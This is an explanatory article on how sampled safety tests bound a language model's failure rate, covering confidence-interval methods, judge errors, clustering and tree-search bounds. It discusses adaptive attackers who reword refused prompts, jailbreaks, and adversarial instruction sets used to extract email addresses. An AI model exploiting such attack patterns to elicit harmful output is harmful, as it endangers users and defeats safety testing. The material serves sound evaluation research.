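# Statistical guarantees from sampled language model outputs: what i.i.d. sampling assumes and how adaptive prompting breaks it

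## What a sampled guarantee claims, and the argument built on it

A sampled guarantee is a statistical claim about how often a language model fails, based on a limited number of test outputs. The tester runs the model on randomly drawn prompts, counts the outputs that break some rule, and converts the count into an upper limit on the failure rate. A typical result is "With 95% confidence, fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful." The method treats the model as a black box, so an outside tester can apply it to a commercial system without seeing its weights. The statistics are old and sound. Most problems arise when people take such a figure as a reason to call the model safe.

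### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and this repeats until the sampler picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The response to a fixed prompt is therefore a random variable, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. One unlikely token early on can change everything after it. In one of the paper's experiments, a meaningless-looking token, "IAA", had a very low probability but was still among the ten most likely choices, and harmful text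 followed when the sampler picked it.

A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler departs from the most likely token. It also affects safety. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt, they saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Any claimed failure rate therefore applies only to a model at a particular temperature.

At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output never varies, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature 0 on a request about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The outputs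 differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on its load. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Some of a hosted model's randomness therefore comes from other customers' requests. Users also cannot always reduce the randomness that comes from sampling. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

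### Prompts, judges and the failure rate

Nobody can test every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Testers instead sample prompts from a probability distribution over prompts, called the prompt distribution and written P. P can be a log of past traffic in which every entry is equally likely, or a program that assembles prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such programs. One of its example programs takes a random path through a graph of related harm-seeking questions and puts each question on the path to the model in turn, so each sample is an entire conversation.

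A judge then decides whether each output is a failure. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The choice of judge affects the result, as does any cutoff it uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that scores outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, the failure rates would have been at least as high.

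Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates can be large compared with the failure rates at issue. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed guarantees for the judges themselves. On a benchmark of about 300,000 labeled prompt-response pairs, their tightest method could certify only that a judge's error rate was below 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. These are upper limits on one benchmark, and they count false alarms as well as misses, but they are more than a hundred times larger than 0.1%. A reported failure rate is the share of outputs that the judge labeled as failures, so it leaves out any failures the judge missed.

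A draw is one unit of the test: a prompt or whole conversation, the sampled output, and the verdict on it. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one draw is a failure. Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same probability distribution and none affects the others. A probably approximately correct (PAC) bound is a statement that p is at most some number ε, produced by a procedure that is wrong with probability at most δ. The confidence level, 1 − δ, describes the procedure. If many testers repeated the whole test from scratch at δ = 0.05, at least 95% of them would publish a true bound in the long run.

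The name comes from learning theory. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant said that a machine can learn a concept from examples if, whatever distribution the examples come from, it produces with high probability a program that is wrong on only a small share of them. "Probably" corresponds to δ and "approximately" to ε. Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds ten types, his formula shows that about 2,900 random draws are enough to have seen, with 99% confidence, the types that make up all but 1% of the marbles, however common or rare each type is. Bounds on language models also hold for any distribution, but they don't involve learning. A learner chooses one program out of many after seeing the data, and its error bound has to account for that choice. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), the bound for a program that fits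 all N examples is [ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)] / N, where w is the weight the learner gave that program beforehand. A tester who only wants one model's failure rate has a single hypothesis, that the model does not fail. Its weight is 1 from the start, so the first term is zero and the bound is ln(1/δ)/N.

### Two sources of randomness, two failure rates

Chance enters a draw twice, first when the tester picks the prompt and again when the sampler produces the output. This gives two quantities that are easy to confuse. The failure rate on one fixed prompt x, written r(x), is the share of outputs to x that the judge would label as failures if the model answered x again and again. The failure rate over a distribution, p, is the average of r(x) over all prompts, weighted by how likely each is under P:

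p = Σ P(x) · r(x)

Three thousand outputs to a single prompt bound r(x) for that prompt but give no information about any other. If each output instead comes from a different prompt, the sample bounds p but gives very little information about r(x) for any particular x.

Angell and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations vary the prompt and take only one or a few outputs for each. They instead took many outputs for each of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). When they first took a single output per request, always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.0, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. For many prompts, therefore,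 r(x) is above zero but so small that a single output will almost never reveal it.

The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose one model fails on every prompt with probability 1 in 1,000, and another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have p = 0.1%. A test with one output per prompt can't distinguish them, because each draw is a failure with probability 0.001 under either model. But anyone who finds one of the second model's failing prompts can use it to make the model fail every time.

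*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the general form of this split, in which the total variance of a score is the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. The two imaginary models have the same total variance, but all of it lies between answers in the first and between prompts in the second. Separating the two parts requires repeated answers to the same prompt. On capability benchmarks, Wang found that the variation between answers is typically the larger part when two models are compared question by question. It is an open question whether this holds for rare safety failures, because a benchmark on which models score 50% is very different from a test on which models almost never fail.

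### From a clean test to a claim of safety

The rest of the discussion uses this example. A developer draws 3,000 prompts from past user traffic and generates one output for each with a new model. A judge checks the outputs and finds no failures. The developer reports a failure rate "below 0.1% with 95% confidence", which follows from the formula above with N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05.

A model can have a nonzero failure rate even when a sample contains no failures. Nazeri and colleagues show this by asking a small Llama model how to rob a bank. In one configuration, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful outputs and gave an upper limit of 10% on r(x). They then used a directed search through possible continuations to prove that r(x) was at least about one in a million.

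The example is close to real practice. In June 2026, OpenAI announced a method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a uniform sample of user turns from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that point, and generate the next response with the unreleased model. A grader with frozen instructions labels each response for a given kind of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds and expressed the rates per 100,000 turns. Their sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files, so P here is the distribution of a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. They also publish forecasts and check them against real traffic after release, which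 a bound alone does not provide. They acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

Getting from the developer's report to "this model is safe to deploy" takes six premises.

1. **The draws were independent.** This is false if draws share a common cause, for instance if several hundred of the 3,000 prompts are near-copies sent by one automated account.
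2. **The testers fixed the system, the judge and the analysis before they saw the data.** This is false if they read the outputs, adjust the system prompt or the judge's cutoff, and report a count from the same 3,000 prompts.
3. **The prompt distribution is the relevant one.** This is false if the harm that matters comes from requests that past traffic hardly contains.
4. **A low rate per attempt means little harm over all attempts.** This is false if there are enough attempts, or if a single failure is grave enough: at a million prompts a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures daily.
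5. **Deployment draws follow the same law as the test draws.** This is false if the users, their tools or the system itself change after the test, so that the law met in deployment, written Q, differs from P.
6. **Nobody picks prompts in response to outputs.** This is false as soon as a user whose request the model has refused rewords it and tries again.

If the draws were dependent or the testers tuned the system on their own data, the 95% figure is wrong and the developer has no valid bound. The other four premises can fail while the bound remains true of the test. In that case, the developer may have accurately measured ordinary traffic when a different quantity matters for the argument, or the measured rate may still be too high for the volume of use.

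The premise that the law stays the same is easily confused with the premise that a fixed law generates the prompts at all. For the law to stay the same, Lamb and colleagues require the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the prompt distribution to remain unchanged between certification and deployment. They add that the distribution may include adversarial prompts. An i.i.d. test can therefore include jailbreaks, provided that a fixed law generates them. If traffic drifts, the developer can draw a fresh sample from the new Q and compute a new bound. But an attacker who reads each output before writing the next prompt leaves no fixed law to sample from, because the probability of the next prompt depends on the output the model has just produced. The imaginary model with its failures concentrated on one prompt in 1,000, for example, fails 0.1% of the time on random traffic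 but 100% of the time against someone who has found one of those prompts and keeps sending it.

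## How the bound is computed, and what exactly it bounds

The developer's figure of 0.1% is the upper limit on p, the failure rate above which a test with no failures would be too unlikely to be plausible. A model that fails 1% of the time would almost certainly have failed at least once in 3,000 draws, while one that fails 0.01% of the time would usually have passed them all.

### The bound for a clean test

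If every draw fails with the same probability p, each one passes with probability 1 − p. If the draws are also independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n draws pass is

(1 − p)^n

For n = 3,000, this chance is 22% when p is 0.05%, 5.0% when p is 0.1%, and 0.25% when p is 0.2%. The tester picks a threshold δ and rules out every p for which (1 − p)^n ≤ δ. The rates that remain satisfy

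p < 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

The expression on the right is slightly larger than the exact limit, so it is also a valid bound, and it is easier to calculate by hand. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives both for classifiers, but the proof requires only a yes-or-no verdict on each draw. For 3,000 clean draws, the exact limit is 0.0998% at 95% confidence and 0.153% at 99%.

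Drug safety researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which they call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit is an upper bound, so it is high in a small trial even if the drug is harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula with an adjustable δ for other confidence levels.

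### When some draws fail

With k failures, the tester needs the chance of seeing k or fewer, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 0 to k:

Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), for j = 0, …, k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n draws fail. The upper limit is the value of p at which this sum equals δ. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934. When k = 0, it reduces to the clean-test formula. One failure in the developer's 3,000 draws would raise the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. Ten failures, an observed rate of 0.33%, would raise it to 0.56%.

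The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more failures would have probability δ. Many software packages report both limits and assign δ/2 to each. The "95%" upper limit for a test with no failures is then ln(40)/n, or 0.12% for the developer, who could no longer claim 0.1%. Anyone publishing a limit should therefore say whether it is one-sided.

A more familiar method treats the observed rate p̂ as normally distributed and extends the interval about two standard errors on each side. It is unreliable for rare failures because the estimated standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero whenever no draw fails. Even three draws without a failure would give an interval containing only a failure rate of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained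 the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They also consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer an approximation, the Wilson interval. That is reasonable advice for comparing benchmark scores, but it suits a guarantee less well. For 3,000 clean draws, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.090%. A model with a failure rate of 0.095% would pass all 3,000 draws 5.8% of the time, and each time the tester would publish a false limit. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wide enough that the error rate never exceeds δ.

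### Why Hoeffding's bound is so much looser

Many papers use a simpler formula based on an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For the developer's data this gives 2.2%, which is 22 times the exact limit. Both limits are valid at 95% confidence, but Hoeffding's is looser because it overestimates the chance of a clean test. If p is 0.1%, the real chance of 3,000 clean draws is 5.0%, but Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that it is at most e^(−2np²), which is 99.4%. Under that bound, a clean test gives almost no reason to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

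Hoeffding's formula loses precision when failures are rare. In Langford's derivation, the exact chance of a clean test is e^(−n·c), where c = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. Hoeffding's formula replaces c with 2p², which is 500 times too small at p = 0.1%. Langford attributes the difference to variance. A single pass-or-fail draw has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and shrinks towards zero as failures become rare, and Hoeffding's formula does not account for this. The loss is small when failures are common. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 trials, the exact 90% interval is 30% to 47%, and Hoeffding's formula gives 26% to 50%. Hoeffding's inequality has the advantage of also working for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as graded ratings of harm.

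The difference has a large effect on the cost of a test:

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean draws needed, 95% | Clean draws needed, 99% | Draws needed if one fails, 95% | Clean draws needed with Hoeffding's bound, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 4.7 million | about 1.5 trillion |

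With the exact bound, lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many draws, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more. Claiming a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires 2,995 draws with no failures, just five fewer than the developer's 3,000.

### Which steps need independence, and which need a common rate

The clean-test formula assumes that all draws share the same p, so each has the same chance of passing, and that the draws are independent, so those chances can be multiplied. The Clopper-Pearson sum relies on both assumptions in the same way.

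The upper limit can do without the common p. Suppose that draw i has its own failure probability p_i, and write p̄ for the average of these. The chance of a clean test is then the product of the terms (1 − p_i), and for any given average this product is largest when all the terms are equal:

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n) ≤ (1 − p̄)^n

Unequal rates therefore make a clean test less likely, and the usual limit still holds for the average rate. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove the corresponding result for tests with failures. At any confidence level of 75% or more, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit remains valid for p̄ unless exactly one draw passes. The lower limit can fall slightly short of its nominal confidence when exactly one draw fails. By their formula, a nominal 95% lower limit has a true confidence of 94.9% in the worst case.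 Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give formulas for the tightest limits when the rates differ, and for a clean test their upper limit is again 1 − δ^(1/n).

This result is useful for tests on a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a safety team writes 3,000 prompts by hand, samples one output for each, and finds no failures. The per-prompt rates r(x) surely differ, but as long as the outputs are independent, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the average of r(x) over its list is below 0.1%. It cannot extend the claim to other prompts, because it did not draw the list at random from a larger distribution. The developer, by contrast, drew prompts at random from P, so before the prompt is known, every draw has the same failure probability, p.

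The independence assumption is much harder to replace. If the 3,000 draws were all copies of a single draw, the chance of a test with no failures would be 1 − p, and a model that fails half the time would pass half of its tests. Real tests fall between full independence and this extreme. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify. The next section covers draws that fail together.

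### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level is a property of the procedure, not the probability that a particular model is safe. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly confuse the two. An imaginary population of models shows how much the confidence level and this probability can differ.

Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, of which 990 have a failure rate of 0.12% and ten have a rate of 0.01%. They take 3,000 draws from each model and compute a one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures is 2.7% for a model with the higher rate and 74% for one with the lower rate, so about 27 of the 990 and seven of the ten pass cleanly. The testers report "below 0.1%" for all 34, and the report is false for the 27 with the higher rate. In the other 966 tests at least one draw fails, so the limit is 0.16% or higher, which is true for all of those models.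 The limits are therefore wrong in 27 of the 1,000 tests, well within the 5% that the procedure allows, but about four in five of the clean reports are wrong.

A tester can use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that this particular model fails less than 0.1% of the time, but must first assume how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If the tester treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, 3,000 clean draws give a 95% probability that p is below 0.0998%, which matches the confidence limit to three digits. That assumption is hard to defend, since it gives a failure rate above 50% the same chance as one below. A tester who knew the mix of models in the imaginary population would put the probability that a clean report is true at about 21%. The confidence limit requires no assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand, but it does not give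 the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.1%.

The 5% also depends on the tester fixing the number of draws beforehand. A tester who computes a new limit after every draw and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more often. Methods covered later give limits that stay valid when the tester checks repeatedly.

### A single prompt

Testers can also apply the Clopper-Pearson method to r(x), the failure rate on one fixed prompt x. All the randomness then comes from the sampler. The tester submits the same prompt repeatedly in fresh conversations, so independence is easier to arrange than in a sample of user traffic. Nazeri and colleagues describe this use of the interval and point out its main weakness. If the test finds no failures, the lower limit is zero however many outputs the tester collects, so the data remain compatible with a model that never fails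 on that prompt.

Temperature strongly affects whether the lower limit of the 99% interval rises above zero. In one test, the lower limit stayed at zero at a temperature of 0.7, while at 1.0 each of the four harmful outputs made the whole interval jump upwards. More sampling does not steadily narrow the interval, because a single rare failure can raise both limits.

Their own method produces a lower limit above zero without relying on random sampling to find a failure. It requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. All possible outputs to a prompt form a tree, where the root is the empty output and each branch adds one token. The search explores part of this tree. When it reaches a partial output that the judge labels harmful, it stops following that branch and adds the probability of generating that partial output to a running total. The method assumes that no continuation can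 make a harmful partial output harmless again, so all its continuations count as harmful too. Exploring more of the tree can only increase the total or leave it unchanged, so the total is a true lower limit on r(x) and needs no confidence level.

Most of the tree is harmless, so the order of the search matters. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model and record the internal activations that each set produces in the model under test. The difference between the two sets' average activations gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search favors branches that are both probable and aligned with that direction. If the direction predicts harmful text poorly, the search finds less of the harmful text and the lower limit is weaker but still true.

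The upper limit from sampling can be far above the lower limit from the tree search, as in the earlier bank robbery example. For another dangerous request to a small Llama model, again with a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling at temperature 0.8 gave an upper limit of 4.9%. That is about 80,000 times the tree search's lower limit of 6 in 10 million. At temperature 0.2, the proven lower limit fell to about 4 × 10^(−19), too small to matter in practice.

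Sampling works better than tree search when failures are common. In one configuration, the judge flagged 8.6% of a larger Llama model's outputs at temperature 1.0 on a request about robbing a bank. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit was 2.4%, while the harmful outputs found by tree search had a total probability of only 4 in a billion. A model can phrase a harmful answer in very many ways, each very unlikely, and a search limited to 1,000 tokens can add up the probabilities of only a few.

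### BEAVER: limits on both sides, and a distribution of prompts

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the same kind of tree but tracks the total probabilities of complete outputs the judge has passed, those it has failed, and everything still unresolved. The rate r(x) is at least the failed probability and at most the sum of the failed and unresolved probabilities. BEAVER always explores the most probable unresolved branch next, and stops when every remaining branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance.

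The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary model that is asked to list the files in a folder and responds by writing a command. The judge fails any answer that contains a command for deleting files or changing permissions, or that mentions the system's password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

1. BEAVER computes the probabilities of the first token. The listing command "ls" has 0.60, "echo" has 0.15, the deletion command "rm" has 0.12, and three other options share the remaining 0.13.
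2. It follows the most probable branches to complete answers. Two versions of the listing command, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.18, pass the judge, and so does an "echo" command with probability 0.10. The passed total is 0.58.
3. A command that deletes the users' home folder has probability 0.09 and fails.
4. The most probable branches left have a probability of 0.06 each, below the tolerance, so BEAVER stops.

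The probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.58 and 0.91, so r(x) lies between 9% and 42%. The gap of 33 percentage points is the total probability of the branches that BEAVER did not resolve. BEAVER used eight forward passes, each a single run of the model to compute next-token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this type can reach the same tolerance with fewer passes.

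BEAVER can show that a prompt is safe or that it is risky, while the method of Nazeri and colleagues can only show that it is risky. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if r(x) is above 10%. They wrote their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran both methods on 50 prompts that invite toxic text, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. BEAVER showed that 47 of the prompts were risky, and the other method showed that 20 were. The 10% threshold suits BEAVER, though, because its search starts with the most likely outputs and so works best when failures are fairly common. Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to expose extremely rare failures.

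The unresolved share also limits how strong a safety claim BEAVER can support. On a test of insecure code, with answers capped at 32 tokens, the average gap between the two limits for a small Qwen model was 25 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 took about five times as many forward passes and still left a gap of 15 points. Proving that r(x) is below 0.1% would require an unresolved share below 0.1%. BEAVER came closer on a privacy test with email addresses of at most 16 tokens as answers, where the average gap was between 0.4 and 4.3 points, depending on the model.

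Wadhwa and colleagues return to random sampling to extend their results from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. For the privacy test, they built 10,000 prompts by combining each of 50 requests for a person's email address with 200 adversarial sets of instructions. They drew 300 of these at random and ran BEAVER on each one. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of writing an address from a list of 3,294 found in the leaked emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Across the five models tested, between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts were risky. They then used Clopper-Pearson intervals to calculate, with 95% confidence for each model taken separately, a lower limit on the share of the 10,000 prompts that are risky. The smallest of these limits was 42.6%.

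This 42% is a share of prompts, while p is the average of r(x) over all prompts. If at least 42% of prompts have failure rates above 10%, though, p must be above 4.2%. The upper ends of the same intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would label risky. The truly risky share could be higher, because BEAVER left some prompts undecided, as many as 52 of the 300 for one model, and the count treats all of these as not risky.

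### The bound counts the judge's verdicts

All of these methods measure how often the judge flags an output, but people usually want to know how often the model actually fails. The same issue arises in medicine, where the rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, advises readers to check both when a report finds no adverse events.

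A real failure either gets flagged or gets missed, so

true failure rate ≤ flagged rate + rate of missed failures

There is an inequality here because some flagged outputs may be false alarms. If the judge misses a share m of all real failures, the rate of missed failures is m times the true failure rate, and rearranging gives

true failure rate ≤ flagged rate / (1 − m)

Suppose the developer's judge misses 20% of real failures. The test showed that the flagged rate is below 0.1%, so the true failure rate is below 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%. To support the original claim of 0.1%, the developer would need to show that the flagged rate is below 0.08%, which takes 3,744 clean draws. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit on the true failure rate rises to 0.2%, and if it misses 90%, the limit rises to 1%.

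In practice the developer also has to estimate m, the judge's miss rate. Suppose the judge missed 20 out of 100 outputs that experts had identified as real failures. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two measurements. The upper limits are then 0.123% for the flagged rate and 29% for the miss rate, which together put the true failure rate below about 0.17%.

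Finding the 100 failures is the hard part. If the model fails once in 1,000 draws, experts would need to read about 100,000 outputs to collect them, including outputs the judge had passed. Testers are more likely to take known failures from older models or public collections of harmful text. The judge's miss rate on these may be quite different from its miss rate on the new model's failures, which may be subtler because training has removed the obvious ones.

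The judge's overall error rate cannot replace m. The tightest guarantee that Lamb and colleagues computed for judges puts the overall error rate below 17%. With a guarantee like that for its own traffic, the developer could conclude only that missed failures make up less than 17% of all draws, which would raise the limit on the true failure rate from 0.1% to 17.1%. The judge's record on real failures is far more informative, even though it comes from many fewer examples.

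False alarms don't invalidate an upper limit, since they only raise the flagged rate, but they do undermine a lower limit. In the bank robbery experiment with the larger Llama model, Nazeri and colleagues used a list of words that included "fire" and "tunnel" as their judge. Their lower limit is sound for how often those words appear, but it applies to harm only to the extent that the words indicate harmful advice. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are also relative to the judge, and add that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same judges.

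More draws reduce the uncertainty in the flagged rate but leave m unchanged. If the judge always misses a particular kind of failure, such as harmful advice in a language it handles badly, the model can fail in that way on any number of draws and the test will still find no failures.

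## Independence: when 3,000 outputs are not 3,000 draws

Suppose the developer had drawn only 300 prompts from past traffic and generated ten outputs for each, and the judge had again found no failures among the 3,000 outputs. The developer could no longer claim a failure rate below 0.1% on this traffic. Outputs for the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so without further assumptions the developer could only claim a rate below about 1%.

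### Independence and identical distribution

Draws are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others, and identically distributed if they all come from the same probability distribution. Draws can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The imaginary model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Suppose a tester picks one prompt at random and samples two outputs from it. Each output has a 0.1% chance of failing, so the two are identically distributed, but they are not independent because they share a prompt. Both fail in one test in 1,000. If they were independent, both would fail in only one test in a million. A tester who instead sends a cooking question and a request for bomb-making instructions, in separate conversations, gets outputs that are independent but have very different failure probabilities.

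Whether repeated outputs count as independent also depends on which rate the tester is estimating. Ten outputs to a fixed prompt x are independent draws for estimating r(x), but not for generalizing to other prompts. As with the safety team's hand-written list, the 0.1% limit holds for the average of r(x) over the 300 chosen prompts, but not for the traffic as a whole, which the developer sampled only 300 times.

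### Where dependence comes from

Outputs can be dependent even when their prompts differ. Test writers often fill one template with different names or numbers, or ask several questions about one passage of text. When a language model writes the prompts, those from one session tend to be similar because the model sees the earlier ones as it writes each new one. With agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step of the same episode. Sixty episodes of 50 steps give 3,000 verdicts, but even if no step fails, the tester can conclude only that fewer than 4.9% of episodes contain a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats human attackers the same way, counting a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial when each probe is shaped by the previous answers.

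If the developer picks entries uniformly at random from a traffic log that contains near-copies, the picks are independent, and the limit holds for that log, no matter how much of it came from one automated account. The log is weaker evidence about traffic in general, where that account might send far more prompts or none. For claims about general traffic, the account is a more suitable unit than the prompt.

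### The design effect

A cluster is a group of draws with a common source, here the ten outputs to one prompt. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. For repeated outputs, ρ equals the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, so it is 0 if the model fails equally often on every prompt and 1 if it always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest.

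If each verdict has variance σ², the sum of m verdicts from one cluster has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Its variance is

mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Kish proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people within neighborhoods, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate the failure rate with the same variance. With ten outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the developer's 3,000 outputs have an effective sample size of about 545. Putting 545 into the clean-test formula gives a limit of 0.55%.

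More outputs per prompt would hardly help, because the outputs from one prompt count for at most 1/ρ independent draws. At ρ = 0.5, 300 prompts give the equivalent of at most 600 independent draws, however many outputs are sampled from each.

Researchers have measured correlations between outputs ranging from almost none to almost complete. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, repeated each of 120 prompts 20 times. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared school math problems built from templates with coding tasks taken from software repositories. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same item ten times.

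| Common source | Draws per cluster | Correlation | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt (*Who Gets Named*) | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| One math template (Qiu) | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| One code repository (Qiu) | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| One maintenance rule (*DiagnosticIQ*) | about 45 | 0.90 | about 40 |
| One item, same judge (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 10 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.4 |

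Even a low correlation within clusters matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions in each subject. One pair had a design effect of 31.5. At that cluster size, a correlation of less than 0.04 is enough to produce such an effect. Some data have almost no clustering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined human votes in which people rarely reused a prompt, and allowing for clusters barely changed the uncertainty.

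### Why 545 is only an approximation

The design effect describes variance, but a clean-test limit depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which can differ widely between models with the same failure rate and correlation. Suppose one model fails half the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Another always fails on 0.25% of prompts and fails 0.25% of the time on the rest. Both have a failure rate of about 0.5% and a correlation of about 0.5. The first passes the developer's test 4.9% of the time and the second 0.03% of the time, while the formula with 545 draws gives 6.5% for both.

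Kaur therefore calls the substitution a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that r(x) follows a beta distribution across prompts. With ρ set to 0.5, this model would give the developer a limit of 0.34%. That limit may not hold if r(x) follows a different distribution. For example, a language model that fails half the time on 0.8% of prompts, and never on the rest, has a failure rate of 0.4% and a correlation of almost 0.5. It passes the test 9% of the time, so the tester would publish a false limit more often than the promised 5%.

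Estimating ρ is the larger difficulty. In a clean test all verdicts are the same, so there is no variation from which to estimate a correlation. Survey statisticians have the same problem. According to the documentation for *svyciprop*, a function that computes confidence intervals from survey data, none of its methods works when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated intervals based on estimated effective sample sizes and set aside every sample whose estimated variance was zero. Even in the remaining samples, all the intervals fell short of their stated confidence under clustering when they used a simple estimate of the design effect.

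The developer could use ρ from another test, but that value may not apply. Qiu found that the correlation within repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of 129 systems on the same coding tasks. The correlation also depends on which event the tester counts. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) analyzes a collection of documents in which 1,000 rows were equivalent to 217 independent observations for locating the median score but 621 for locating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on common errors is therefore weak evidence about the correlation among rare, serious failures.

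### A guarantee that counts prompts

The developer can do without ρ by treating each prompt and its ten outputs as a single draw, which fails if any of the ten outputs fails. The 300 prompts came independently from P, so these 300 draws are i.i.d. however strongly the outputs within each one depend on each other. The clean-test formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

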